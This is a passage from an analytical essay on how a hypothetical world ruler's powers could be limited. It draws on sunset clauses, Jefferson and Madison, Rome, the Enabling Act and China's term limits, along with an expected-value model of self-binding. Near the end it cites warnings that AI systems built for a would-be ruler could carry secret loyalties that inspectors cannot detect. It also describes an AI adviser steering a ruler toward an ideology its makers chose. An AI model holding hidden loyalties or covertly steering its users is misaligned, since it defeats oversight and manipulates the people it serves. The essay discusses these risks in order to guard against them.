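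If the machine really included everyone, it would take account of people whom the ruler would never have invited to a council, and the ruler could not suppress their predicted views through intimidation. But while people can object when someone misrepresents them in a discussion, they could not easily dispute the machine's account of their wishes. It might predict that they would agree if they were wiser, and they would have no way to tell whether it was right. The ruler also chooses whose wishes count and how far to idealise them, and could rerun the calculation with different settings until it liked the answer.

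### Who declares the deliberation finished

A ruler may also be tempted to end a discussion among living people when the majority happens to agree with it. Suppose opinion in an assembly shifts, and each year there is an independent 10% chance that a majority briefly supports the ruler's plan for the galaxies. A ruler that can close the discussion whenever it likes has an 88% chance of getting its majority within twenty years, compared with 10% if it has to name the year of the vote in advance. A fixed date removes this advantage, but it may arrive before anyone has found the decisive argument.

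Letting the assembly decide when it has finished takes the choice away from the ruler. But its members would have a reason to carry on, because they would lose their importance once they stopped. They might also stop too soon if most of them wanted to start enjoying the galaxies.

Yudkowsky considered a more limited safeguard for his machine, in which one person, whom he called the last judge, could look at the predicted outcome and veto it. The judge could prevent a disastrous outcome but could not choose a different one. This safeguard would offer little protection if the judge were the ruler or someone the ruler had appointed.

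A rule could instead end the deliberation when people agree, for instance when nine-tenths of them have supported the same conclusion for a century. But a ruler can produce agreement by means other than argument. China's newspapers contained far less disagreement in 1958 than in May 1957, but not because the party had won the debate. A century of agreement would be good evidence only if dissenters had been independent, safe and able to influence decisions throughout.

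Agreement may also never come, because people who start from different values might reflect perfectly and still disagree. More time would not help then, and they would have to bargain. Each group could stop deliberating when it was ready and take its share of the galaxies, much as Forethought's powerholders do. Nobody would need the authority to declare that everyone else had finished thinking. But once the first group had left, the others might be unable to call it back, even if they later discovered that it had made a terrible mistake.

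## Powers that expire and decisions that can be undone

If a power ends on a fixed date, nobody has to decide when the ruler has held it long enough. Suppose a world ruler takes the power to close newspapers during an epidemic, to stop dangerous rumours. If the power has no end date, the editors must get somebody to repeal it once the epidemic is over. A sunset clause that ends it after a year would instead require the ruler to get somebody to renew it. The ruler has the same power in the first year either way, but when people cannot agree afterwards, the power ends only if it has a sunset clause.

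### Jefferson's case for expiry

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that the dead have no rights over the earth and so cannot bind the living. He calculated from a French mortality table that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. He concluded that every law and constitution naturally expires after about 19 years, when most of the adults who could have agreed to it are dead, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

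Jefferson argued that laws should expire even if the living can always repeal the ones they dislike. He thought repeal would be just as good only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. He objected that the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them. He concluded that a law with an end date is "much more manageable" than one that stays in force until people repeal it.

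A simple example shows how much the default matters. Suppose three bodies must all agree before anything passes, and each decides independently.

| | Chance that each body wants to keep the law | Chance that the law survives if ending it takes a repeal | Chance that it survives if keeping it takes a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad law | 20% | 49% | 0.8% |
| Good law | 80% | 99% | 51% |

A sunset clause removes the bad law almost every time, whereas the law would survive about half the time if removing it required a repeal. But the sunset clause also ends the good law about half the time.

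### Madison's reply

James Madison raised this second danger in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790. The obstacles Jefferson had listed to repealing an oppressive law would make it just as hard to renew a necessary one.

Madison thought the harm would depend on what was expiring. A constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, and each revision would create new factions. There might also be a gap between the end of the old government and the start of a new one.

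Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so if those laws lapsed together, people who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached. People would have less reason to work steadily, and the shrewdest would profit at the expense of everyone else.

Madison also defended some debts that outlast the people who incur them. Jefferson had imagined a generation that borrows money to "eat, drink, and be merry", pays no interest for 19 years, and leaves its successors to pay 12⅝% of the original loan every year forever. That is about the yearly interest on a 5% loan after 19 years of unpaid interest have been added to the debt. Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements. If one generation borrows to repel an invader, its grandchildren benefit and can fairly help to pay.

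Madison preferred to assume that people consent to an old law if they do not object to it. He did not reject expiry altogether, and said he would be glad to see the principle adopted as a "salutary curb" on burdens that the living impose on their successors. But silence is poor evidence of consent under a ruler who punishes objections, as in China in the year after the Hundred Flowers purge, when hardly anyone objected to Communist rule.

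Together, the two letters suggest that exceptional powers should have an end date, because their lapse restores an order that already works, and that ordinary rules should stay in place. A world ruler should therefore set an end date for its power to close newspapers, but not for the law that protects them.

If people stopped dying, Jefferson's arithmetic would not help the ruler choose an expiry date. By his reckoning, a law expires once most of the adults who accepted it have died, and that would never happen. The ruler would need another reason for choosing 19 years or any other number.

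### What a sunset clause needs

A sunset clause can limit a ruler only under three conditions. The ruler must be unable to move the expiry date. Someone else must decide on renewal and be able to refuse safely. A successor must also be able to take over, because people will renew almost any power if the alternative is chaos.

For centuries, the Roman Republic limited the power of its emergency rulers. In an emergency, one of the two consuls, the elected heads of government, would appoint a dictator for a particular task, such as fighting a war or holding an election. By tradition he served at most six months, though not all recorded cases fit that limit. Custom required him to resign as soon as he finished the task. He needed the Senate's permission to spend public money. The consuls stayed in office under him, so an ordinary government was ready to resume when he left.

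Other Romans also held dictators to their assigned task. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius Capitolinus became dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a rite against plague. He began raising an army for a war instead, and his opponents forced him to resign and prosecuted him the following year.

The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, just after winning a civil war. An assembly made him dictator to write laws and restore the state, with no end date and with immunity for anything he had done or would do. He resigned voluntarily within about three years, which shows that a ruler may give up power when nobody can make him, but he had also shown later generals how to take power.

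Julius Caesar held the dictatorship for eleven days in 49 BC, then for about a year from 48 BC. In 46 BC he received it for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. His armies had won another civil war, so those who formally granted these terms could hardly refuse. The lengthening terms resemble lock-in escape velocity, in which leaders use each secure period to obtain a longer one. Conspirators killed Caesar within weeks of the last grant, and Mark Antony passed a law abolishing the dictatorship, but neither act brought back the Republic. When senators offered Augustus the title in 22 BC, he declined it because he could rule without it.

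### Germany's four-year law

On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag, the German parliament, voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. This Enabling Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, or sooner if another government replaced Hitler's. The government had kept out all the Communist deputies, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber during the vote.

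Germany had used temporary laws of this kind before. Hitler's government took part of its law's title from one passed in December 1923, which lapsed on schedule the following February. At that time the Reichstag still had several parties, and the government depended on their support.

By mid-July 1933 the Nazis were the only legal party, so Hitler controlled the Reichstag, which would decide whether to renew his powers. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Extension of the “Enabling Act”*, the Reichstag by then served mainly to give the regime an air of legitimacy. It renewed the Enabling Act on 30 January 1937 and again on 30 January 1939, more than two years before the first extension ran out. The second extension lasted until 10 May 1943.

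Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, reprints the official papers on these renewals and a count of the laws that followed the Act. Up to the end of the regime, the cabinet made 986 laws and the Reichstag passed seven, two of which extended the Act.

In 1943 Hitler decided not to convene the Reichstag on the usual January date. In March an official in his chancellery wrote a memo listing the options for the Enabling Act. The Reichstag could renew it late and backdate the renewal, Hitler could extend it by decree, or the cabinet could use a 1934 law that already let it change the constitution. The government could also let the Act expire, since the public took it for granted that the government issued laws with Hitler's signature, and only a few lawyers would remember that the Act was the legal basis.

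On 10 May 1943, the day the Enabling Act expired, Hitler decreed that the government would go on using the powers the Act gave it. He set no new end date and reserved the right to ask the Reichstag for confirmation later. Gerhard Wacke, a jurist writing in 1944, called the expiry a formality because nobody could seriously imagine going back to the constitution of early 1933. The Allies repealed the Act in September 1945, after Germany's defeat.

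An earlier expiry date would probably not have helped. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor who voted for the Act, recalled in 1946 that he had tried to arrange a six-month limit with Hitler's conservative partners. Thomas Esser, a party colleague, called his story of a deal with those partners a fairy tale. A six-month limit would have expired in September 1933. The Nazis had become the only legal party two months earlier, less than four months after the Act passed. A sunset clause has to take effect before the holder of the power can gain control of whoever decides on renewal.

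### China's two terms

China's 1982 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms. STV News' *China clears way for President Xi Jinping to rule for life* explains that Deng Xiaoping, then the country's leader, wanted to prevent another lifelong dictatorship like Mao's. Presidents Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each left after their second term.

On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's parliament, removed the presidential term limit. The South China Morning Post reported 2,958 votes in favour, two against and three abstentions, with one invalid ballot and 16 deputies absent. If each deputy who voted had an independent 1% chance of voting against, there would have been about thirty votes against. The result therefore shows little about what the deputies thought.

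China's parliament voted to scrap presidential term limits in 2018. JURIST's *China parliament votes to scrap presidential term limits* (2018) shows that the old article tied the president's term to the parliament's and barred anyone from serving "more than two consecutive terms". The deputies deleted the two-term limit. Xi Jinping cast the first ballot himself while censors deleted criticism online, as Hong Kong Free Press reported in *China officially scraps presidential term limits* (2018). Six days later the deputies reappointed Xi with all 2,970 votes, according to DW's *China's President Xi Jinping sworn in again* (2018).

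The presidential limit had never covered the most powerful positions, the heads of the Communist Party and of its military commission, and Deng had led the country without ever being president. The limit may still have helped make handovers normal, but it depended on party leaders who wanted handovers, and the deputies who could have defended it owed their seats to the party.

The deputies removed the limit five years before it would have affected Xi, who could have stayed until 2023 under the old rule. The Reichstag's 1939 vote also came early. Acting early lets a ruler choose a moment when it is strong and its opponents are not yet preparing for the deadline. A constitution could prevent this by allowing a renewal vote, or any change to the limit, only in the last few months of a term.

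### What it takes to undo a decision

Even when a power expires on time, its effects may last. If the Enabling Act had lapsed in 1937, that would not have brought back anyone the regime had killed. A ruler with a five-year power to distribute the galaxies could give them all away in the first year. Time limits therefore work best for powers whose effects other people can later undo.

Whether a decision is reversible depends on what people could undo, who could undo it, until when, and what they would have to spend or give up to do so. The examples in this table run roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

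| Decision | What undoing it would take | Who could do it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax | A new law and perhaps refunds | Any later government | Almost any time, though some ruined businesses will not return |
| A surveillance system | Switching it off and deleting every copy of the records | The people who control it | Until it stops critics from organising |
| The allocation of star systems | Taking them back from their owners | A power able to reach and defeat the owners | Until the owners are too distant or too strong |
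| The design of new beings | Changing or replacing beings who may not want it | Their makers, or the beings themselves | Until they exist in large numbers |
| A ruler's alteration of its own mind | A record of the old mind and somebody willing to restore it | Possibly nobody except the ruler | Until the alteration takes effect |
| Extinction | Nothing would be enough | Nobody | Until it happens |

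A decision that is technically easy to reverse can become very hard to reverse politically. Engineers could switch off a surveillance system in an afternoon, which is quicker than refunding a tax, but its operators can use it to find the people campaigning to end it.

Similarly, a ruler's technicians may be able to restore its earlier mind from a stored copy, but a ruler that has edited itself to want a cruel creed, and to keep wanting it, will not order them to. If an ordinary person did the same, relatives or a court might be able to step in. A supreme ruler's alteration is much harder to reverse because nobody else has the authority to intervene.

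Creating new beings is hard to undo for moral as well as practical reasons. If a ruler creates a billion contented servants and later decides that it was wrong to design them that way, it cannot start again without destroying or remaking people who like being as they are. Giving them rights may also be irreversible. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought expects that almost all future beings will be digital, and that if they could vote they would soon hold nearly all the votes. No later election could then take the vote away without their agreement. Refusing them the vote could be hard to reverse too, because their owners might never want to give up the profits they had grown used to.

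### When waiting closes options

Other things keep changing while an irreversible decision is postponed, even when postponing it seems prudent. If a ruler waits to decide whether digital workers should have rights, companies may build an economy on owning them. If governments wait to agree on who may claim the asteroids, someone may start mining them. Even if nobody acts, the expansion of the universe slowly carries distant galaxies out of reach.

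Suppose a ruler must choose between two uses for the galaxies. It thinks the first has a 60% chance of being right, and ten years of study would show which use is right. But each year of study carries some risk that an accident or a rebellion will take the choice away and leave nothing worth having. If that risk is 3% a year, the ruler has a 74% chance of still being able to choose after ten years, so waiting is better than choosing now. If the risk is 6% a year, that chance falls to 54%, and waiting is worse. Waiting and choosing now are equally good when the risk is about 5% a year.

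A world ruler can usually wait longer to decide than one country among many can, because no rival will seize the galaxies while it deliberates. But postponing the largest decisions leaves the present ruler in charge of them, and if that ruler is bad, the people living under it suffer for longer.

### Temporary limits on claiming space

MacAskill's proposals in *How to Make the Future Better* apply both delay and expiry to the resources of space. He gives two reasons why these resources matter so much. The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that took most of the sun's output could outgrow everyone else without using force. And nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so dividing them up may determine most of what happens in the future.

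At present he thinks the likely rule is "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes a resource first holds it indefinitely. He suggests several restrictions that would delay this:

- Governments could ban the ownership or use of certain kinds or amounts of space resources.
- A new law or treaty could forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes.
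- Countries could require multilateral approval before anyone claims resources within the solar system.

Any of these could be temporary, or could take effect only after a particular event. MacAskill's examples of such events are the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and the growth of the space economy to 1% of the size of Earth's. A conditional ban may be easier to agree on than an immediate one, because it doesn't restrict companies unless development is as fast as MacAskill fears.

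The condition has to take effect early enough for governments to act. If the space economy doubled every six months while Earth's stayed the same size, the space economy would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's to 100% in about three years and four months. Governments would have to check the figures, bring the ban into force and stop ships already under construction within that time. Whoever compiled the figures would also have some control over when the ban began.

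MacAskill thinks a small clause in a new space law might pass without much opposition today because few officials expect rapid settlement in the next few decades. He warns that once they do expect it, it may be only a few years away. His shorter account of the same priorities, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, suggests working for a shared understanding that the Outer Space Treaty already makes such grabs illegal.

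Distance makes expiry more useful in one respect. An order recalling settlers from a star 1,000 light years away would take 1,000 years to arrive, but a time limit in the settlers' own machines could take effect without any message. However, a renewal of their permission would have to leave 1,000 years before the old one ran out, long before anyone knew how the settlers had behaved.

Among many countries, the proposed ban on claiming the solar system stops any of them from overpowering the rest. In a world that already has one ruler, it stops anyone from growing strong enough to challenge that ruler, who would therefore have a selfish reason to renew the ban whenever it expires.

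### Interim rules for advanced AI

MacAskill wants reauthorisation clauses in all major new laws and institutions, because AGI could otherwise enforce them indefinitely. He thinks these clauses matter most where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, as with the rights of AI systems and the governance of a project to build AGI. A clause might require renewal after 20 years. It might instead require renewal after a certain amount of computation, since a society of fast digital minds could do centuries of thinking in one year.

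A clock that counts computation would give such a society regular chances to reconsider, however fast it thought. But a ruler could manipulate this clock more easily than a calendar. A ruler that owned the computers could leave them idle to delay an expiry it feared, or run pointless calculations to make a law that restrained it expire sooner.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964 and started negotiating permanent ones in 1969, which came into force in 1973. MacAskill argues that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the US-led project.

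The interim terms stayed in force during the negotiations, so Intelsat avoided the gap that Madison feared. But anyone who likes the interim terms can keep them by dragging out the talks. The United States had a majority of the votes under the interim terms, but it also wanted the other countries to stay. The leader of an AGI project that no longer needed its partners could let the talks go on forever.

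Other proposals in the same essay rely on repeated short commitments. The United States could promise to limit how much new power generation it builds in a given year, and China could do the same if the United States kept its promise. Each country could stop cooperating the next year if the other had cheated. A country with a long lead in AI could also stop and restart its own development, using each pause to assess the situation. The yearly promises depend on a rival who can retaliate, which a world ruler would not have. A ruler could still pause its own projects, but it could end the pause whenever it wished.

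### Whether a ruler could let its own powers lapse

A single power could easily put time limits on its subordinates' powers. It could give a governor emergency powers for a year, then either renew them or let ordinary officials take over. This would catch many local mistakes, as the Roman arrangement did, but it would not limit the ruler's own powers.

The ruler could use an AI enforcer to make sure its own powers expire on time. If it had the power to close newspapers for one year during an epidemic, police robots would refuse any order to close one after that year. This is simpler than guaranteeing elections, since the enforcer mostly needs a reliable clock. It would need more judgement if the ruler tried to get the same power under another name, as Hitler's officials could have done with their law of 1934.

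The ruler would also need somebody independent to decide on renewals. If its own appointees decide, the enforcer will accept votes like those of 1937 and 2018. A rule could make each renewal harder than the last, so that even a fairly friendly council would eventually refuse. Under South Africa's 1996 constitution, parliament can first extend a state of emergency by an ordinary majority, but any later extension needs 60%. A higher threshold would not help against a council that always votes unanimously.

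A ruler could avoid the problem by forbidding renewal. The power to close newspapers would then end even if a worse epidemic had just begun, which is the kind of harm Madison expected from expiry. A ruler could reduce the harm by forbidding renewal only for powers that people can manage without. The power to close newspapers is probably one of these, since officials could still publish corrections.

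There is no such choice with command of the police and the army, because somebody must hold it. Bhutan's constitution can require a king to retire at 65 because an heir is ready to replace him, and parliament and the courts keep working in the meantime. If a world ruler's command lapsed with no successor, the only army in the world would have no commander, and its officers might fight for control of it.

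The ruler could hand over its powers in stages, beginning with newspapers and courts and leaving the armed forces until last. Each stage would show whether the new holders were competent while the ruler could still correct them. But before the last stage, the successor would need officers who knew its orders and were ready to follow them, and with those officers it could probably take command a year before the appointed day.

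## Whether self-binding makes the gamble correctable

A sunset clause or an enforcer, however well designed, protects people only if their ruler adopts it. A small model can show how much this matters. It assumes that a world ruler's course is either good (value 1) or bad (value 0). If the ruler has bound itself and the binding holds, people can still repair a bad course by finding the error and correcting it. A binding can also do harm if people use it to abandon a good course, as when a demagogue persuades voters to repeal a wise law.

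### An expected-value model

The numbers in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

| Symbol | The chance that... | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | the ruler's course is good | 0.4 |
| a₁ | a ruler with a good course binds itself | varies |
| a₂ | a ruler with a bad course binds itself | varies |
| h | the binding holds | 0.5 |
| d | somebody finds the error | 0.5 |
| e | somebody repairs the error after finding it | 0.8 |
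| f | the procedure spoils a good course | 0.05 |

The expected value of the future is then

V = g(1 − a₁f) + (1 − g)a₂hde

The part before the plus sign counts the good courses that stay good. The part after it counts the bad courses that people repair. With these values, h × d × e is 0.2, so a binding rescues one bad course in five. The result depends on which rulers bind themselves:

| Who binds | Good rulers who bind | Bad rulers who bind | V |
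|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Half of each kind | 50% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Mostly good rulers | 90% | 10% | 0.39 |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

If good and bad rulers both bind themselves half the time, the future is somewhat better than with no binding. If it is mostly the good rulers who bind themselves, the future is slightly worse than with no binding, because the procedure spoils a few good courses and corrects hardly any bad ones. Even if every ruler binds itself, the future turns out badly half the time.

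Binding adds (1 − g)a₂hde to the expected value and takes away ga₁f. It therefore helps only if

a₂/a₁ > gf / [(1 − g)hde]

With the illustrative values, the right-hand side is 0.02 divided by 0.12, or one sixth. Binding therefore helps on average only if bad rulers bind themselves at least a sixth as often as good ones.

Binding is also worth less to people who trust the ruler more. If both kinds of ruler bind equally often, binding helps only when g is below 0.8. Seth Herd, who expects a secure ruler to improve with time, put the chance of a good outcome at 90% or more. At 90%, universal binding would lower V from 0.90 to about 0.88. People who share his confidence should want a binding procedure only if it hardly ever spoils a good course.

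The model crudely treats all bad courses alike. A world where the ruler tortures people for fun is much worse than a dull one, and arguably worse than an empty one. If every bad course has a value of −1, each repair gains twice as much. Binding then helps slightly even when 90% of good rulers and 10% of bad ones adopt it, provided that the good courses it spoils end up worthless rather than terrible. But the rulers who would do the most harm are probably the least willing to accept limits.

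### The rulers who most need binding

Self-binding has a selection problem, because the rulers who most need it are the least likely to adopt it. A ruler who worries about its own mistakes has a reason to protect the newspapers, while one who plans to commit crimes has a reason not to. If 40% of rulers are on a good course, and 90% of them bind themselves but only 10% of the others do, then about 86% of the rulers who bind themselves were already on a good course, and about 93% of those who refuse are on a bad one.

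A similar problem arises in the study of the long-term future. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. The forum guide *Option value* traces the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Some writers apply it to human extinction, arguing that humanity should make sure it survives, even if its future might be bad, because later generations will know more and can still choose to end civilisation.

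*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that people in a terrible future would probably lack the ability or the motivation to make that choice, since otherwise their world would not have become so terrible. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think that most of the harm in possible futures comes from those controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people can today. It also quotes Lukas Gloor's observation that if careful, open-minded altruists end up in charge, they will already have averted most bad futures.

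The comparison counts against self-binding only if bad courses come from bad people. Many might come from sincere rulers who are wrong, and such rulers may bind themselves just as readily when wrong as when right. Suppose that half the bad courses come from sincere rulers who bind themselves 90% of the time, and the other half from rulers who never do. Rulers on bad courses then bind themselves 45% of the time on average, and V rises to about 0.44. Self-binding is thus a plausible remedy for honest mistakes but a poor one for malice. Gloor makes a similar concession about option value, since even careful altruists may later learn something that changes their minds.

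However, sincere rulers also have reasons to refuse. MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* that power helps people protect whatever they value, so leaving their values open to change can look reckless to them. A liberal ruler might ask why it should risk a fascist successor. MacAskill's example is Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Each queen had seen how completely a new ruler could undo a predecessor's religion, so tolerance looked dangerous. A ruler who is sure of its course will see every binding as a chance for somebody to ruin it, and the model includes that risk as f.

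### Demanding the promise before the victory

Supporters could avoid the selection problem by refusing to help anyone who had not already accepted limits. Every candidate who needed help would then have to accept them, whatever its intentions. In the model, a₁ and a₂ both rise to 1, and V becomes 0.38 + 0.24h, where h is how often the limits hold against a ruler who accepted them only to win. If they hold half the time, V is 0.50. If they hold less than one time in twelve, the only rulers still obeying them are those who needed them least, so demanding limits does more harm than good.

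Before electing a pope, the cardinals of the Catholic Church sometimes agreed on conditions that the winner would have to respect. Historians call such an agreement a capitulation. According to the Catholic reference site New Advent, the first authentic example dates from the election of Innocent VI in 1352. The cardinals wanted a say in naming, punishing and removing cardinals, in appointments to the papal provinces, and in managing church property. In 1353 Innocent declared that the agreement did not bind him.

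Later cardinals kept trying, with more far-reaching terms. The Cardinals of the Holy Roman Church, an online reference work, records that all but one of them signed a very strong capitulation before the election of 1464 to secure more power in the next reign. Paul II won the election and treated the terms as advice.

The cardinals could bargain with a candidate for pope only until they elected him. Afterwards they could neither dismiss him nor cut off his income, and he chose the new cardinals. The English Parliament did better after 1688 because it still controlled most of the king's money. A demand made in advance therefore works only if the people who make it can still withhold something from the winner after the victory.

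Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. It recommends measures that could leave people able to withhold cooperation from a ruler. The report urges governments to set principles for their own use of AI, increase their oversight of the leading AI projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A president whose army, police and treasury each used AI from a different company would find it harder to take over all three.

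These measures might stop anyone from becoming sole ruler, which would be better than binding one afterwards. But they would not stop a candidate who had prepared carefully. According to the same report, AI systems could have secret loyalties that inspectors would struggle to detect. A candidate could therefore sign every promise while its engineers built systems that obeyed only the candidate.

### One ruler or several armed rivals

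A ruler who never binds itself might still leave the future open. MacAskill grants that a global dictator could later give up power or reflect at length on its values. But he thinks a dictatorship makes permanent entrenchment more likely, since a dictator may well want it and would be able to get it. He also thinks it makes extensive reflection less likely, since a dictator doesn't have to answer critics. A dictatorship also loses the gains from moral trade, in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them. Some of this applies even to a democratic world government, which would have no competitors to push it to change.

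Herd's case for a single ruler rests on how bad he expects the alternative to be. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he compares a world where many people own self-improving AI systems to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but each owner has reason to strike, because the first to attack probably wins and there is no later round in which to punish them. Vicious people might therefore win simply because kinder people waited.

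In Herd and cousin_it's *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, Herd adds that ordinary weapons are a poor analogy for AI. A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, while a powerful AI system could invent a weapon that destroys a city. Preventing this might require watching everyone constantly, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that sharing AI was meant to avoid.

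His opponent, cousin_it, replies that defences improve along with weapons. If someone makes a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can design a cure, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. He also cites India, where famines killed many millions under British rule and nothing on that scale happened after independence. The example supports sharing political power, since voters and journalists can punish a government that lets people starve. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because independence did not give every Indian the means to kill millions.

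A commenter objected that cousin_it is betting on defence against every weapon anyone ever invents, and Herd agreed. If even one weapon strongly favoured the attacker, any small group willing to use it could threaten everyone. cousin_it admits that he can't rule out such a weapon, but thinks the danger from an all-powerful ruler is much more certain.

To see how much depends on defence, suppose ten rivals each have a 0.1% chance per year of launching an attack that would ruin the world, and a divided world that survives a century has a 70% chance of following a good course.

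| Share of attacks that defences stop | Chance of surviving a century | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.26 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.63 |

A single ruler was worth 0.40 without binding and 0.50 if every ruler bound itself. On these numbers, even an unbound ruler is a better bet than rivals if defences stop fewer than about 44% of attacks. If defences stop more than about 66%, rivals are better than even a bound ruler. Self-binding changes the answer only between those two figures. It can't settle the disagreement between Herd and cousin_it, which is mainly about weapons.

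Divided power doesn't guarantee correction either. MacAskill describes a future in which defending territory is so much easier than attacking it that every power keeps what it has forever. This would prevent the destructive wars that Herd fears. It would also mean that nobody could rescue the subjects of a cruel regime, though one regime's mistake would no longer affect everyone. In Myerson's model, a ruler with no challengers lacks a reason to keep its promises. Rivals would give it some reason, but only if they could threaten it.

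Some arrangements fall between one owner and many. Herd himself thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than an individual, and that a group directed by a democratic process would be much better still. Another participant in the debate suggested letting everyone use the same powerful AI under restrictions the public chooses, such as a ban on helping anyone make nuclear or biological weapons. Such proposals are meant to keep dangerous weapons out of most people's hands without giving one person control over everybody. They are unfinished, and their supporters would still have to stop the people who run the computers from taking over.

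### Mistakes that remove the people who would notice them

All these estimates assume that the chance of finding an error, d, is the same for every kind of error. But some mistakes reduce d to zero, such as causing extinction, which leaves nobody to complain, or designing subjects to be so content that they never want to complain. Bhutan's expulsions also made its elections less likely to reveal the error, though to a lesser extent.

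Well-meaning people could make this kind of mistake. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work in the same way. If so, parents and governments who gave each new generation the best values they knew would stop that progress, perhaps with general approval. Adults might also edit their own minds, and MacAskill imagines strong social pressure on them to adopt an unshakeable horror of whatever views their community finds unacceptable. If one of those views were true, nobody in the community could find out.

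The ruler can lose its ability to notice mistakes without any such editing. A commenter on the debate between Herd and cousin_it imagines giving absolute power to a three-year-old who gets everything it asks for, never faces a difficulty it did not request, and matures only if it asks to, which it probably never would. The commenter also points out that an AI adviser could lead the ruler towards Confucianism, Christianity or an ideology the AI had invented, depending on how its makers had built it. The ruler might regard the result as its own mature opinion.

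Defenders of self-binding can reply that a ruler doesn't have to recognise a mistake to forbid the acts that would hide it. Officials can usually tell that someone is about to rewrite a million minds, even if they can't tell whether the new values are wrong. The ruler could therefore ban a short list of acts that nobody could undo, such as mental changes that make a belief permanent. It could also require every new generation to include many people whose values nobody had chosen. These rules would work by prevention, so they would not depend on anyone noticing the error later.

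If half of all bad courses destroyed the ability to notice them, the average value of d would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. With every ruler binding itself, V would fall from 0.50 to 0.44. A ban that turned half of those hidden mistakes into ordinary ones would raise V to 0.47.

The reply has limits. Parents and schools have always shaped children's values, so the ruler would have to decide where education ends and design begins. A strict ban would also stop people from removing a tendency to sadism from their own minds. And a ban covers only acts whose danger somebody has foreseen. A future society might unknowingly create beings that suffer but cannot show it, and then debate freely for a thousand years without anyone raising the subject of their suffering.

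### Living at a good ruler's mercy

Suppose instead that the ruler's course is good and it never makes a mistake. This future has the highest possible value in the model, 1, but the people living in it would still have a serious complaint on Philip Pettit's account of freedom.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) argues that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power over them, a condition he calls non-domination. Many philosophers, following Isaiah Berlin, hold instead that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Pettit objects that a slave with a kindly master may do whatever he likes, but only because the master lets him. Pettit compares the master to a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could close any of them at will.

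Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have this freedom among themselves if they can look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or defer because of a difference in power. An editor whose newspaper stays open only as long as the ruler allows fails the test, however often the ruler praises her work, because she still has reason to stay on good terms with the ruler.

Self-restraint would not stop a ruler from dominating people. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) quotes Pettit as writing that even someone who believes interference is wrong might still interfere out of weakness or malice. Only external checks can end the domination, by removing the option to interfere, replacing it or putting it "cognitively off the menu". A ruler that had edited its mind until it could no longer consider closing a newspaper might fit the last case, since Pettit allows that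 an inner obstacle can count if it disables a person as a phobia does. But the ruler would still dominate people in every matter it had not edited out.

One objection to Pettit is that non-domination is only a complicated name for security against interference. If a ruler is certain never to interfere, its subjects have all the security they could want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* answers with the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so avoids more and more beatings. His life improves, but few people would say he is becoming free. Republicans want to reduce the master's power over the slave, and do not think it is enough to make the master a better person.

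The example is persuasive about slavery, though slaves suffer from much more than their master's power to interfere. Non-domination also can't be the only thing that matters. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical community whose rules control every detail of life but follow fair and well-known procedures. Nobody there has arbitrary power, yet most people would not want to live there. Some might prefer a reliable ruler who left them alone.

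Simpson argues that if citizens are strong enough to resist their government together, they are also strong enough to oppress any one citizen. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him. All three are benevolent, so he is safe, but only while they stay that way. Simpson concludes that everyone who lives among other people is subject to domination on Pettit's definition, and that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue. A defender of the single ruler might then say that its subjects are no worse off than anybody else.

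Pettit replies that the people as a whole would not dominate individuals, because they could muster enough support to act together only over complaints against the government. That seems too hopeful, since majorities have often united against an unpopular minority. But Simpson's argument doesn't show that a world ruler would dominate people no more than ordinary neighbours do. A mob has to recruit members, some of whom may refuse, whereas a supreme ruler has only to change its own mind. Even if nobody can escape domination completely, people can be dominated much more or much less.

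Pettit thinks even a strong state can make and enforce laws without dominating anyone if the people share equal control over how it does so. For that, they need courts, independent media and the freedom to protest as well as elections. Someone who loses under a law made this way can put it down to tough luck, because the system gave her as much influence as anyone else. An editor whose newspaper closes under rules that the ruler wrote alone has no reason to see the closure as tough luck.

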